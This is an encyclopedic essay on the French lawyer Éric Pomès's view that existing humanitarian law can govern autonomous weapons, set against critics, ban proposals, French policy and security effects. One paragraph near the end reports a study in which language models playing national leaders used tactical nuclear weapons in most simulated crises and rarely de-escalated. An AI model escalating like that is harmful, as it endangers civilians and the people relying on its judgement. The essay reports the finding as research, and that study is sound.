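# Éric Pomès on the law and ethics of autonomous weapons

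## Who Éric Pomès is and what Pomès has written on military robots

Éric Pomès is a French specialist in public international law who holds that the existing law of war is flexible enough to govern military robots. Pomès has also opposed the campaign to ban "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, arguing that present rules are enough to prevent and punish abuses.

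Pomès is *maître de conférences* (tenured lecturer) in public law at the Institut catholique d'études supérieures (ICES), a Catholic university institute in La Roche-sur-Yon, in western France. Pomès's 447-page textbook, *Droit international public* (2012), covers the law between states in general. The known works by Pomès on robots and drones are a book chapter and a journal article from 2015, an article in English from 2017, and a talk in Toulon in February 2026. All four deal with law or strategy rather than ethics. The evidence for what Pomès argues in them comes only from the abstracts of the two articles, one sentence about the chapter by an editor of the book, and the title of the talk.

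### Drones, autonomous weapons and the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. In a manual from the French Ministère des Armées, the term is another name for *jus in bello*, the law of conduct in war, and distinct from *jus ad bellum*, the law on when a state may resort to force. A state can respect the first and breach the second, for example with a drone strike that hits only enemy fighters but takes place in a country where the state had no right to use force.

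IHL also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to assess whether the weapon complies with the law, as the International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *New technologies and warfare*. The committee adds that old rules may not be clear enough for a technology with unfamiliar characteristics. Much of the disagreement over Pomès's thesis is about how serious this problem is.

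Talks on new rules for autonomous weapons have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that prohibits or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its member states began discussing "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (SALA in French) in Geneva in the spring of 2014. Human Rights Watch (2016), which campaigns for a preventive ban, counted three meetings of experts before the treaty's review conference in December 2016. A group of governmental experts later took over the work. Pomès's chapter and both articles date from the first years of these talks, when a ban was under discussion and no government knew what form new rules might take.

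The drones that armies used in those years belong to a different category from the weapons on the Geneva agenda. Eddazi (2018), in *Le droit à l'épreuve des drones militaires*, the proceedings of a law conference in Orléans, describes military drones as machines that people pilot remotely in the air, on land, and on or under the sea, for tasks from surveillance to combat. Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft that carry weapons, such as the drones with Hellfire missiles that the United States has used for targeted killings in Afghanistan and Yemen. Their operators may sit thousands of kilometres from the target, but a person usually still decides to fire.

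An autonomous weapon makes that last decision without a person. In the *Rapport du Rapporteur spécial sur les exécutions extrajudiciaires, sommaires ou arbitraires*, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, defined "lethal autonomous robots" as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. The US Department of Defense had adopted nearly the same wording in 2012, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS) in War and Laws of War*. An autopilot does not meet the definition. In *Terminator Ethics* (2014), Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who also wrote for the 2015 volume, pointed out that a human is still present when a drone flies itself, whereas the premise of SALA is that no human is "in the loop", or taking part in the decision to attack.

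This second category had no agreed example until 10 June 2026, when, as de Roucy Rochegonde (2026) reports, the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy disclosed that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, during a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Pomès's chapter and articles all predate that test by at least six years.

### The Saint-Cyr programme and the 2015 volume

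Pomès's chapter on killer robots appeared in *Drones et killer robots* (2015), an edited volume whose subtitle asks whether to ban them. Its editors, Ronan Doaré, Didier Danet and Gérard de Boisboissel, worked at the research centre (CREC) of the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan military academies in Brittany, where the French army trains its future officers. The chapter is Pomès's documented connection with Saint-Cyr.

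CREC began studying the robotisation of the battlefield in 2010, according to the record of its later proceedings, *Les enjeux de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux* (2022). Some of the early work reached American officers through *Robots on the battlefield* (Doaré, Danet and colleagues, 2014). The US Army's press at Fort Leavenworth published this collection, which included chapters from two earlier European books.

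After 2015 the programme focused on autonomy. A conference in December 2016 aimed to define the term in military robotics, and another in February 2018 covered ways to build legal and ethical norms into the design of robotic weapons. The centre gathered the results in *Autonomie et létalité en robotique militaire* (2018), which describes the drone as indispensable to operations abroad after some fifteen years of use and predicts that autonomy will dominate the next fifteen.

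In November 2021 CREC and the French Red Cross held a joint conference at the defence ministry in Paris, with soldiers, lawyers, scientists and humanitarian workers among the speakers. Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, had declared in March 2018 that France would not let killer robots emerge and would keep a human in the loop at all times. She restated this in April 2019: "Terminator will not parade on July 14". The policy still allowed machines with some autonomy, which can adapt to unknown terrain and relieve soldiers of constant piloting. CREC's *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022), by the philosopher and physicist Dominique Lambert, says that armies want more autonomy partly because missiles and combat aircraft now move so fast that defending against them requires quicker reactions than a human operator's.

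The 2015 volume dates from an earlier stage, when the distinction between drones and killer robots still needed explaining. It has 267 pages and some twenty contributors, military and civilian, and it covers policing as well as war. Danet explained its plan in *Drones et « killer robots »*, on the military-affairs website Theatrum Belli, and began from two premises. The first was that there was no need to hurry. The robots then in service were remote-controlled successors to machines of the Second World War, and Danet expected them to raise only practical questions for a good while. Danet also thought that rules adopted in a hurry would be ignored, as many norms already are. The second premise was that technology does not by itself make conflicts more violent. On this view, the problem with American drone strikes was the policy of targeted killing, and a ban on armed drones would only change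 how the United States carried it out.

The second premise has held up better than the first. It concerns political choice, so an advance in engineering does not refute it. The first was a forecast, and the test near Bakhmut came only nine years later.

The contributors clarify the concepts in the first part of the book. Océane Zubeldia tells the history of military robots, de Boisboissel sets out their tactical advantages, and Stéphane Taillat analyses the American use of drones. The researcher Catherine Tessier proposes a rigorous definition of autonomy in a decision system. Jeangène Vilmer then argues that remote-controlled machines and machines that meet her definition raise such different questions that treating them the same in law would cause serious problems in court.

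The second part describes the law in force, and its contributors are confident about it. Thierry Daups covers the legal framework as a whole, Doaré covers liability for faults and accidents, and Caroline Brandao, a lawyer associated with the Red Cross movement, denies that IHL has any "legal vacuum" on autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. Two lawyers from the defence ministry, Dominik Gerhold and Marion Vironda-Dubray, examine the obligations of armed forces. Danet supports this confidence in existing law with an analogy from private law: the articles of the French Civil Code on liability are older than the motor car, yet judges had no difficulty applying them to road accidents. The analogy shows that a general rule can apply to later technology, but it is a weaker guide to autonomous weapons, since a car of that period had a driver whose conduct the court could judge.

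In a review of the book, *In times of remote-control war*, the barrister Philippe Ryfman, a specialist in humanitarian organisations, found Brandao's view understandable in a lawyer close to the Red Cross but overly optimistic.

Pomès appears in the third part, on whether the law should change. Daups reaches nuanced conclusions and advises caution, while Alexandre Mayol and Julie David recommend practical measures within the existing framework, such as tracing how manufacturers build robots and registering each machine. Jean-Marie Fardeau, then director of Human Rights Watch in France, argues for a preventive ban on fully autonomous weapons. Danet and Pomès oppose a ban in their chapters. Danet argues that it would achieve little in practice because autonomy is so hard to define. Pomès, according to Danet's summary for Theatrum Belli, argues that existing norms are enough to prevent and punish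 abuses committed with autonomous robots.

After a long second part defending current law, the volume presents one advocate of a ban and two opponents, one of them an editor of the book. In the presentation, Danet dismisses the fear of a legal vacuum as "inept". Ryfman admired the book and regretted that it had gone relatively unnoticed, but thought it sometimes favoured military over civilian expertise, and attributed this to the professional positions of the three editors and some of the contributors. Pomès therefore made the argument in a friendly setting, though this does not count against the reasoning.

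The volume's chapters on ethics, its last three, are by other contributors: Lambert, the military engineer Thierry Pichevin, and George Lucas, who taught ethics at the US Naval Academy. According to Danet, they argue that technical and ethical thinking cannot proceed separately, and that designers must be able to build ethical principles into the machines.

### The two articles and the Toulon talk

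The other 2015 text is about strategy. In *Robotisation et sécurité internationale*, an article dated 10 July in the journal PSEI, Pomès (2015) asks whether the spread of military robots causes international insecurity or results from it. Pomès answers that robots can add to insecurity but can also, under certain conditions, help to remedy it. The abstract refers to robotised systems and unmanned vehicles in general, so the article covers more than autonomous weapons, including the remotely piloted machines already in use at the time.

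Two years later Pomès returned to the law with a paper in English, *Technological Innovations and International Humanitarian Law* (Pomès, 2017), published in the *Polish Political Science Yearbook*. Pomès argues, against those who consider IHL outdated, that it is flexible enough to adapt to contemporary conflicts and that declarations that it is obsolete are primarily political.

Robots are only one of the article's subjects. The abstract describes changes in the nature of armed conflict (civil war and "terrorism") and in its means (robotisation and cyberwar). Pomès's keywords include drones, military robotisation and cyber war, but not "autonomous weapon". They also include the IHL rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is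 excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions in attack require commanders to check their targets, choose means that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Of the 29 references in *Technological Innovations and International Humanitarian Law*, ten have titles about cyber operations or cyber security and five have titles about uncrewed, robotic or autonomous weapons. Those five include work on both sides of the question of how far such weapons can satisfy IHL, and one chapter on killer robots and preventive arms control. Pomès evidently knew the specialised debate. But the 2017 article defends IHL across several new forms of warfare, and the 2015 chapter is the text that addresses autonomous weapons directly. A reader who wants to apply the general defence to a machine that picks its own targets has to supply some of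 the steps, because such a machine raises a legal difficulty, the absence of a person at the moment of attack, that civil war and most cyber operations do not.

The latest known item, Université de Toulon's *Actualité de l'encadrement juridique des drones*, is the programme of a study day at the law faculty in Toulon on 6 February 2026. It lists Pomès as a speaker on drones and the law of peacekeeping. The organisers wanted to survey the rules on drones as completely as possible, and brought together nine speakers from universities, the armed forces and industry. They intend to hold the meeting every year. Pomès's talk was in the session on private, public and international law, after two papers on police use of drones. Other sessions covered drones at sea and the regulation of aerial drones.

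Peacekeeping poses different legal problems from open war. Peacekeepers normally deploy with the host state's consent and under a mandate that limits their use of force, and IHL governs their conduct only when they become engaged in the fighting. A drone that watches a ceasefire line for them therefore raises questions about the mandate and the host state's consent well before it raises any about targeting.

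## Whether existing humanitarian law is enough for autonomous weapons

In *Technological Innovations and International Humanitarian Law*, Pomès argues that war has changed in ways that strain IHL, but that the law is flexible enough to adapt, so claims that it is obsolete are mainly political.

Hardly anyone disputes that war has changed or that the changes strain the law. *The shifting battlefield* (2025), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives much the same diagnosis, that new methods of warfare blur the lines between military and civilian and between physical and digital. It also warns that complexity must not become a pretext for non-compliance. Lawyers therefore have good reason to resist calling the law obsolete, because a government that believes the rules are out of date has an excuse to ignore them.

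The argument depends mostly on the flexibility of IHL. Its main rules are general; proportionality, for instance, applies whatever weapon causes the harm. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* describes parts of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as relatively indeterminate, and predicts that AI will make some of them more objective. For situations that no treaty foresaw, IHL also has the Martens clause, which appeals to the laws of humanity and the public conscience. Kowalczewska examines the clause's effect on the regulation of autonomous weapons in *The Role of the Ethical Underpinnings of International Humanitarian Law*, published in the same yearbook as Pomès's article. The clause works best where people already agree on what is acceptable in war, and they do not agree about autonomous weapons.

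There is less historical evidence than one might expect that the law of war is flexible. According to *Technological change and the evolution of the law of war* (2016), lawyers have written a great deal about whether current law can cope with new technology, but relatively little about how the law developed through earlier technical change. Some of that development came through new treaties. States renounced certain explosive projectiles in 1868, prohibited blinding lasers in 1995 before any army had used them, and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Critics want more such additions to the law, so Pomès's thesis requires that armies and courts can adapt the old rules far enough without them.

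The last step, about politics, does little to settle the question. A Polish law article, *Changing ways of conducting armed conflicts* (2022), describes most of the rules on military operations as "mostly obsolete", citing terrorist groups and targeted killing with drones. This legal claim could be right whatever its author's politics.

The strongest critics of autonomous weapons do not call IHL obsolete. Ancelin (2016), in *Les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes (SALA)*, considers it indisputable that IHL applies to these weapons, as it applied to nuclear weapons from their first appearance. Raduslav and Vasilescu (2026), in *The Impact of the Use of New Technologies and Means of Warfare*, argue that autonomous weapons, cyber operations and drones create a "normative vacuum", by which they mainly mean that the existing legal tools are inadequate. They accept that IHL's principles remain valid.

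These critics agree with Pomès that the rules apply, but doubt that a person who uses an autonomous weapon can comply with them. The French defence ministry's ethics committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) had a similar doubt. Its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux* endorsed France's renunciation of SALA and said that these systems would give no assurance of respect for IHL.

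### A two-hour search for radars

The following hypothetical case does not come from Pomès. An army wants to destroy the mobile radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. It launches a munition that circles over a set area for two hours, listens for the signal of one type of radar, and dives on the first one it detects. Nobody can contact it after launch. The area is almost empty when the munition arrives. Seventy minutes later, families fleeing fighting elsewhere stop beside a radar. The radar's crew switches it on, and the munition strikes.

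The legal work starts long before the launch, with the review that IHL requires of every new weapon. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, reviewers must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". They need to know how often the munition mistakes a civilian radar, such as one at an airport, for the military type, whether it stays inside its area, and what it does when the two hours are up. People make all of these judgements, using the munition's behaviour in tests as evidence. They may approve it with conditions, for example that nobody uses it near an airport. The philosopher of technology Asaro (2012) points out in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that Article 36 covers new methods as well as new weapons, so an army that adds autonomous targeting to an approved missile has to review it again.

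A munition with a fixed list of radar signals is fairly easy to review, but a system that learns is harder because it can acquire behaviour that nobody programmed and may change as it processes new data. Raduslav and Vasilescu ask whether the review of such a system should continue while it is in service. They also note that states' review procedures and criteria differ so much that one state may approve a weapon that another considers illegal.

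The next rule is distinction, which under Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits attacks that an army does not or cannot direct at a specific military objective. The munition only matches a signal, so the commander must judge before launch that whatever emits that signal in the area will be a military objective. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

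Wood, who researches the ethics and law of war at the Hamburg University of Technology, discusses a similar weapon, the anti-radiation missile, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026). The missile homes in on radar emissions and may hit a civilian radar station by mistake. Wood argues that the people who fire it must therefore know what civilian radars are nearby, but that the risk does not make the missile inherently indiscriminate. In the illustration, the munition hits a real military radar, so the launch probably satisfies distinction. The families were not the object of the attack, and whether their deaths were lawful depends on the other two rules.

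Proportionality depends on two forecasts, one of civilian harm and one of military advantage. The commander has to make both before launch, and they have to cover the whole two hours. The munition makes neither, and even if it could count the people beside the radar, it would still have no estimate of the military advantage of destroying the radar at that moment. That advantage may be large while friendly aircraft are on their way and very small once they have returned.

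The launch may still have been lawful. Under IHL, commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. This is called the Rendulic rule, after a war crimes trial held after the Second World War. If nothing suggested that civilians would come, the expected harm was low, but if refugees had been using a road through the area all week, the commander should have expected more of them, and the launch may have been unlawful.

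The duty to take precautions in attack is the hardest part of existing law to apply to autonomous weapons. Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Before launch, the commander can choose a smaller area or a shorter search, have someone watch the roads, or pick a munition with a radio link. The duty to call off the attack continues after launch, but in this case nobody can do so. The munition can abort only if its designers foresaw the situation and gave it the means to detect people.

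On a narrow reading, the commander has not broken this duty, because it applies only once the excessive harm becomes apparent, and it was not apparent to anyone. This reading rewards attackers for seeing less, because it then requires less of them. The duties to take constant care and to take all feasible precautions in choosing a weapon count against it. An army would struggle to justify using a munition it could not recall if it had a recallable one available.

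Existing law can deal with clear cases, such as a ten-minute search over open sea, which is easy to defend, or a two-hour search over a refugee route, which is not. For cases in between, Article 57 sets no numerical limit on how long or how large a search may be, and two careful military lawyers could reach different answers. Pomès's thesis holds only if such case-by-case judgements can replace agreed limits.

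### Where the human decision has to fall

Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would object that no person considered the families. He argues that international humanitarian law presupposes human combatants and requires them to deliberate about the lives at stake. In his view, a machine does not fulfil this duty by producing the same result as a careful soldier.

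Asaro's best example is the civilian who joins in the fighting. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under ICRC guidance, an act of direct participation must be likely to cause harm of a certain gravity, must cause that harm directly, and must have the purpose of supporting one side against the other. A shopkeeper with a rifle defending a family against looters does not meet the last condition, but a soldier has to interpret what the shopkeeper is doing and why to see this. Asaro contrasts law with chess, whose rules need no interpretation.

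Asaro argued in 2012 that no known algorithm could draw insight from conflicting interpretations. That technical argument is much weaker today, but Asaro's legal argument does not depend on it. Asaro would not let a machine start an attack by itself, even if it outperformed soldiers, and would have it advise a human instead. This is because a commander can delegate the authority to use force only to another responsible person, whom the commander must then supervise, and a machine cannot bear responsibility. It is also not enough for someone to approve a list of targets on a screen. That person needs training, information and time to think, and must be answerable for the decision.

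If Asaro is right, existing law is enough in a sense Pomès does not intend, because it already prohibits these weapons. Asaro wants a treaty to make the prohibition explicit. The difficulty is that the law only implicitly requires a person to consider each use of force separately. The Protocol's articles on attacks do not state this requirement, and armies have long used mines and some guided missiles that strike without a specific human decision, as Asaro acknowledges.

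Wood reads the same articles in the opposite way, arguing that the principle of distinction binds the people who attack, not their weapons. A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, but nobody considers rifles illegal for that reason. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence", and Wood argues that only agents can act. On this view, an autonomous weapon that a commander has deployed is carrying out a process, much as a shell follows its trajectory.

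Wood tests this with an imagined attack on a command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the soldiers inside. The attacker has a guided bomb that would kill everyone in the building and an autonomous drone that would enter and shoot the soldiers. The drone recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, and the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. Wood stipulates that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. Both weapons fall within that limit, but the attacker must also minimise civilian harm. Wood concludes that the attacker must normally use the drone, unless the army has a pressing need to keep it for another mission.

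This is a strong reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate by nature, but it is less convincing about the cleaner with the mop. The bomb kills the cleaner because the cleaner is in the building, whereas the drone singles the cleaner out and fires. Wood anticipates this objection and answers that the attacker is aiming at the command centre in both cases. That answer works only if the whole deployment counts as one attack. If each shot counts as a separate attack, someone should have verified each target.

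The radar case raises the same problem, because the commander's judgement can properly end at the launch if that is the attack, but if the attack is the dive seventy minutes later, someone had a duty to the families to make a decision at that moment. Article 49 does not specify how long a single attack can last or how many targets it can include. Wood and Asaro disagree more about this than about how flexible IHL is, and Pomès's general defence of flexibility does not resolve their disagreement.

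Wood's case is most persuasive for weapons aimed at equipment in a war between regular armies, where finding a target often means recognising a tank or a warship. Wood extends the case to soldiers, since machines can recognise uniforms. They can also recognise surrender without having to infer hidden intentions, because IHL protects a combatant who clearly expresses the intention to give up, for example by raising both hands.

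In civil wars, where fighters often look like civilians, Wood would have the machine hold fire until someone uses a weapon in a way that makes them a lawful target. It would then not fire on lookouts or people laying roadside bombs, even though the law may allow soldiers to attack them. Wood accepts this because IHL treats a person of doubtful status as a civilian. Ancelin is more sceptical of autonomous weapons in such conflicts, especially in cities and in poor visibility. A trained soldier can change a decision as the target's behaviour changes, whereas in Ancelin's account an autonomous system decides almost at once by matching what it detects to a rule of engagement.

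Raduslav and Vasilescu attribute a view much like Wood's to the US Department of Defense, that the duty to make legal distinctions rests on the person using the weapon. They accept this where an operator has direct and continuous control, but think it leaves open how anyone can effectively control a fully autonomous weapon. Wood replies that predictability is a matter of degree, and that a commander has to ask whether a system is predictable enough for a particular mission. But Wood leaves the commander to decide how much predictability is enough. Raduslav and Vasilescu want states to set technical standards for autonomy and make a standard form of weapons review mandatory. "Vacuum" is too strong a word for the gap in the law, but the radar case supports their complaint that general principles alone lead to inconsistent practice.

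### Who answers for a wrongful strike

In the 2015 chapter, as Danet summarises it, Pomès argues that existing norms can also be used to punish abuses. The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations, and nobody has to prove a criminal state of mind. If the radar launch was unlawful, the state is responsible for it, although the families would still need a court or government willing to take up the claim.

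Individual punishment is more difficult, because a crime normally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a prohibited act. The Protocol makes it a grave breach to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian losses. A commander who saw the families on a video feed and launched anyway may have had that knowledge. One who forgot to ask about the road was careless, which does not amount to knowledge. Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but the munition is not a subordinate and commits no crime. Asaro warned that autonomous weapons could shield commanders in this way.

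The operator who entered the search area and the time limit probably knew less than the commander. The maker can reply that the army used the munition in conditions it was never designed or tested for, while the commander can claim reasonable confidence in its certified capabilities. Raduslav and Vasilescu's account of these defences suggests that both may be sincere. EGE's *Cadre juridique éthique et normatif*, a report from a French school of economic warfare, adds the certifier to those who might be liable. The editorial of the Revue internationale de la Croix-Rouge's *Guerre et nouvelles technologies* (2012) had already raised the questions of whether a proven malfunction clears the operator and whether the designer must then answer for it.

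Prosecuting an autonomous weapon would serve no useful purpose because, as Ancelin points out, it has no intentions, cannot pay reparations and would not be deterred by a conviction.

An accountability gap arises when civilians die unlawfully, or at least wrongly, and nobody had the intent or knowledge that a crime requires. Other weapons can also create this gap. For example, a guided bomb with a faulty fin can kill a family without anyone being a criminal. Wood adds that any breach must trace back to a combatant's choices, and that sending the wrong weapon on a mission is a human failure. Autonomous weapons may even make the facts easier to establish because, as Ancelin notes, a system can record what it did, though someone could later alter the record.

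The more unpredictable a weapon is, the less fair it is to blame its operator. Malfunctions are exceptional with ordinary weapons, but when a weapon's behaviour is hard to foresee, a death for which nobody is criminally liable could become a normal result of using it as intended.

Pomès's claim about punishment is sound if "abuses" means deliberate misuse. The law can convict a commander who knowingly sends an autonomous weapon into a crowd, just as it can convict one who shells the crowd. The claim is much weaker for deaths caused by carelessness or by honest trust in a certified system. IHL can hold the state responsible for these deaths, and the state may also discipline its own soldiers under its military law. Some scholars whom Ancelin cites go further and would treat a weapon as unlawful if its nature made it impossible to establish who was responsible. The radar munition would pass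 that test, since a person chose its target type, search area and two-hour limit, and a court could question that person about each choice.

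## Whether to ban autonomous weapons, and what robots do to international security

Many governments banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, even though the general law of war already governed their use. Pomès's 2015 chapter opposes a similar ban on autonomous weapons. Danet, who also opposed a ban, sums up the reason on Theatrum Belli, writing that existing norms suffice against the abuses people might commit with autonomous robots.

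The words "by means of" imply that the robot is a tool and that whoever uses it commits the abuse. This view gives a reason to reject a ban, because a ban would forbid lawful uses, such as hunting enemy warships in an empty sea, and add little against unlawful uses, which the law already forbids.

The history of mines is a problem for this reasoning because it shows that a ban can be useful even where the law has no gap. IHL already prohibited indiscriminate mine-laying, and a CCW protocol of 1980 restricted mines in more detail, but mines went on maiming civilians. The states that joined the 1997 treaty preferred a flat prohibition to rules that every army applied for itself. A prohibition is also easier to check, since outsiders can find out whether an army owns mines more easily than whether it lays them carefully.

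Danet's own objection is that autonomy is hard to define. In the full sense, autonomy is a human faculty, the ability to set rules of conduct for oneself and act on them, and it helps the law distinguish a person from a thing. Danet concedes that military use of machines with this faculty would require deep changes to the legal and ethical framework, but first asks whether so-called killer robots have it. Danet's confidence in existing law therefore depends on the machines remaining tools.

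Campaigners can avoid the philosophical question by defining autonomous weapons by their function, as Heyns did. But that definition is broad enough to include the automatic guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, and few navies would give up those guns. A narrower definition risks leaving out the weapons that armies most want.

Pomès's and Danet's objections are independent of the volume's view that there was no hurry because robots were still remote-controlled. Someone who rejects that view can still think that present norms suffice or that a ban would be too vague.

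### The case for a treaty

Jean-Marie Fardeau argued for prohibition in the same volume on behalf of Human Rights Watch. Since 2012 the organisation has called for a treaty against developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. It doubts that machines can apply distinction and proportionality, and it points out that they lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing when it would be lawful. It also expects leaders to go to war more readily when fewer of their own troops are at risk, which would shift more of the danger onto civilians.

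Human Rights Watch also relies on the Martens clause, which refers to humanity and the public conscience. The clause is named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the 1899 Hague peace conference, and its modern version is in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I. Human Rights Watch argues that humanity requires respect for the dignity of the person under attack, and that a machine that cannot understand the value of a life cannot show that respect. It cites opinion polls, appeals by scientists and statements by governments that want a ban as evidence of the public conscience.

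In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice described the Martens clause as an effective means of addressing rapid change in military technology, but declined to hold that nuclear weapons were unlawful in every circumstance. The clause is thus a good argument for a treaty, though it is doubtful that it could replace one. It can also support Pomès's side. If the clause already prohibits autonomous weapons, existing norms are sufficient and a treaty would only write the prohibition down. If it does not, the objection based on dignity is a moral one, and states would have to turn it into law.

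In its August 2026 leaflet *Une opportunité unique de prévenir la mise au point d'armes autonomes inacceptables*, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. It would restrict the others by type of target, area, duration, scale of use and situation. The committee accepts that IHL already limits autonomous weapons but argues that the law does not settle every problem. Its main concern is that people who use such a weapon generally do not know what it will strike, when or where, and that AI that can respond differently to the same input makes this unpredictability much worse.

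These restrictions would supply what Article 57 lacks. An army could still send a munition to search for radars, but only for an agreed time and within an agreed area. Pomès's objection to a ban does not apply to this proposal, because a person can consider a ban excessive and still want a treaty to set a time limit. Negotiators would still face a smaller version of Danet's difficulty, because they would have to decide how much unpredictability to allow.

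The ICRC cites blinding lasers as proof that states can act before a weapon spreads. The precedent is encouraging but weak, because many armies want autonomous weapons, whereas few had much use for blinding lasers. The ICRC also rejects the promise that new technology will make war more humane, because it has seen massive and indiscriminate destruction even in the most technologically advanced conflicts. This is good evidence against trusting the promise, though it does not show how much of the destruction was due to the weapons and how much to the orders their users received.

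### The French middle way

In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised the armed forces to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons. It doubted that these weapons could comply with IHL, and argued that they would break the chain of command and go against military ethics. But it accepted lethal weapons "integrating autonomy" (SALIA in French). After assessing the situation, a commander may let such a weapon identify and engage targets within limits of time and space, but remains responsible for the result.

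How much France gives up depends on the definitions. The committee calls a weapon fully autonomous only if it can change its own operating rules beyond the framework its commanders have set, and can act without their assessment of the situation. Few armies would want such a weapon. A munition that searches a fixed area for radars and chooses which one to hit is autonomous by the usual definition, but the committee's opinion would allow it. This supports one part of Danet's warning, that a government can renounce "autonomous weapons" and keep most of the weapons that others call by that name.

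The committee's ethical objection is that an officer in command who leaves the decision to a machine gives up a judgement that belongs to the profession. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, describes a wider worry: soldiers' licence to kill rests on their own exposure to death, and courage and honour may fade when robots take the risk. Remotely piloted drones raise the same worry, so it is a poorer reason for singling out autonomy than the objection about command, which is specific to autonomous weapons.

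France will soon have to apply the distinction. According to de Roucy-Rochegonde, its Pendragon project is due to give the army its first robotic combat unit from summer 2027, with about fifteen ground robots and sixty aerial drones that can carry out missions with complete autonomy. Whether the unit's use complies with the committee's opinion will depend on the limits its commanders set and how well they know the situation when they send it out.

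### Robots as a cause and a result of insecurity

Human Rights Watch fears that robots make war easier to start. That is a claim about security, the subject of Pomès's July 2015 article. In its abstract, Pomès allows that robots can either increase insecurity or help to remedy it, but does not name the conditions under which they would help. The mechanisms below come from other authors and from the general theory of arms races.

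In international relations theory, the security dilemma is a model in which weapons both cause insecurity and result from it. A state arms because it feels threatened. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the new weapons are for defence, so it arms too, and both end up less safe. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when defending is easier than attacking and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

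Drones may sometimes meet Jervis's first condition. In Ukraine they threaten anyone who moves near the front line, which makes advancing difficult. Autonomous weapons fall short of the second, because the same drone can guard a trench or attack a city, and a rival cannot see the software that makes it autonomous.

Ukraine also shows how insecurity creates demand for robots, as the invasion did there. De Roucy-Rochegonde describes Ukraine's use of AI as part of a levelling strategy, in which an outnumbered army uses technology to make up for its lack of soldiers. On 13 April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukrainian forces had captured an enemy position using only robots and drones.

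Robots add to insecurity when they spread to new users. According to de Roucy-Rochegonde, ten non-state armed groups had access to armed drones in 2010, and 469 used them in attacks in 2025, including 58 that did so for the first time. These figures cover armed drones in general, so they show how quickly a cheap weapon spreads but provide little evidence about autonomy.

Speed is a danger more specific to autonomy. If two armies rely on automated systems, one side's system can detect something and strike, the other's can strike back, and each may treat the other's adjustments as new threats. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had several days to write to each other and step back. De Roucy-Rochegonde warns that leaders might have only minutes or seconds in a crisis driven by automated systems, and that a side that paused to consult a human would be at a disadvantage.

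In a related test, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three advanced language models play out 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and tried to de-escalate only 18 per cent of the time after an opponent's strike. They played national leaders, so the result is more relevant to AI in high command than to a drone that picks out a tank.

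Robots can plausibly reduce insecurity by helping rivals watch each other. An unarmed drone over a ceasefire line can show both sides that nobody has advanced, if both trust its pictures and neither uses it to find targets. They can also clear mines without risking a person's life. Neither task requires a weapon that selects its own targets, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent either.

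The case for a ban depends partly on whether robots cause insecurity or only result from it. If they only result from it, prohibiting them would not remove that insecurity, and frightened states would stay out of the treaty or leave it. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban treaty because of the Russian threat. If robots also cause insecurity, states have a reason to limit them together, even if none would do so alone. In a 2022 CREC paper, Lambert writes that a single state can either renounce self-learning, networked autonomous weapons and endanger itself, or use them and risk losing control of them. A treaty that bound every side would reduce the danger of renouncing them, but only if each side could check what the others' software does.

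Pomès's article also complicates the chapter's thesis. IHL does not limit how many autonomous weapons a state builds, and it has no rule to stop two automated forces from escalating a border incident. Even if existing norms could prevent every unlawful strike, the insecurity Pomès acknowledges would remain, and governments would need arms control or agreements on crisis communication to deal with it.

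### Autonomous strikes in Ukraine

The evidence for the 2024 killings near Bakhmut is Kokhanovskyy's account, which ntv presents as an arms producer's claim in *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026). Tyson (2026) reports in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* that there were ten quadcopters, and quotes a drone maker: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

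A commander who took that sentence literally would struggle to comply with the principle of distinction, since "everything" includes medics, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. The launch could still have been lawful if the commander had good reason to believe that only active fighters were in the area. The ICRC's proposal would remove the need for this judgement by banning autonomous weapons that target people.

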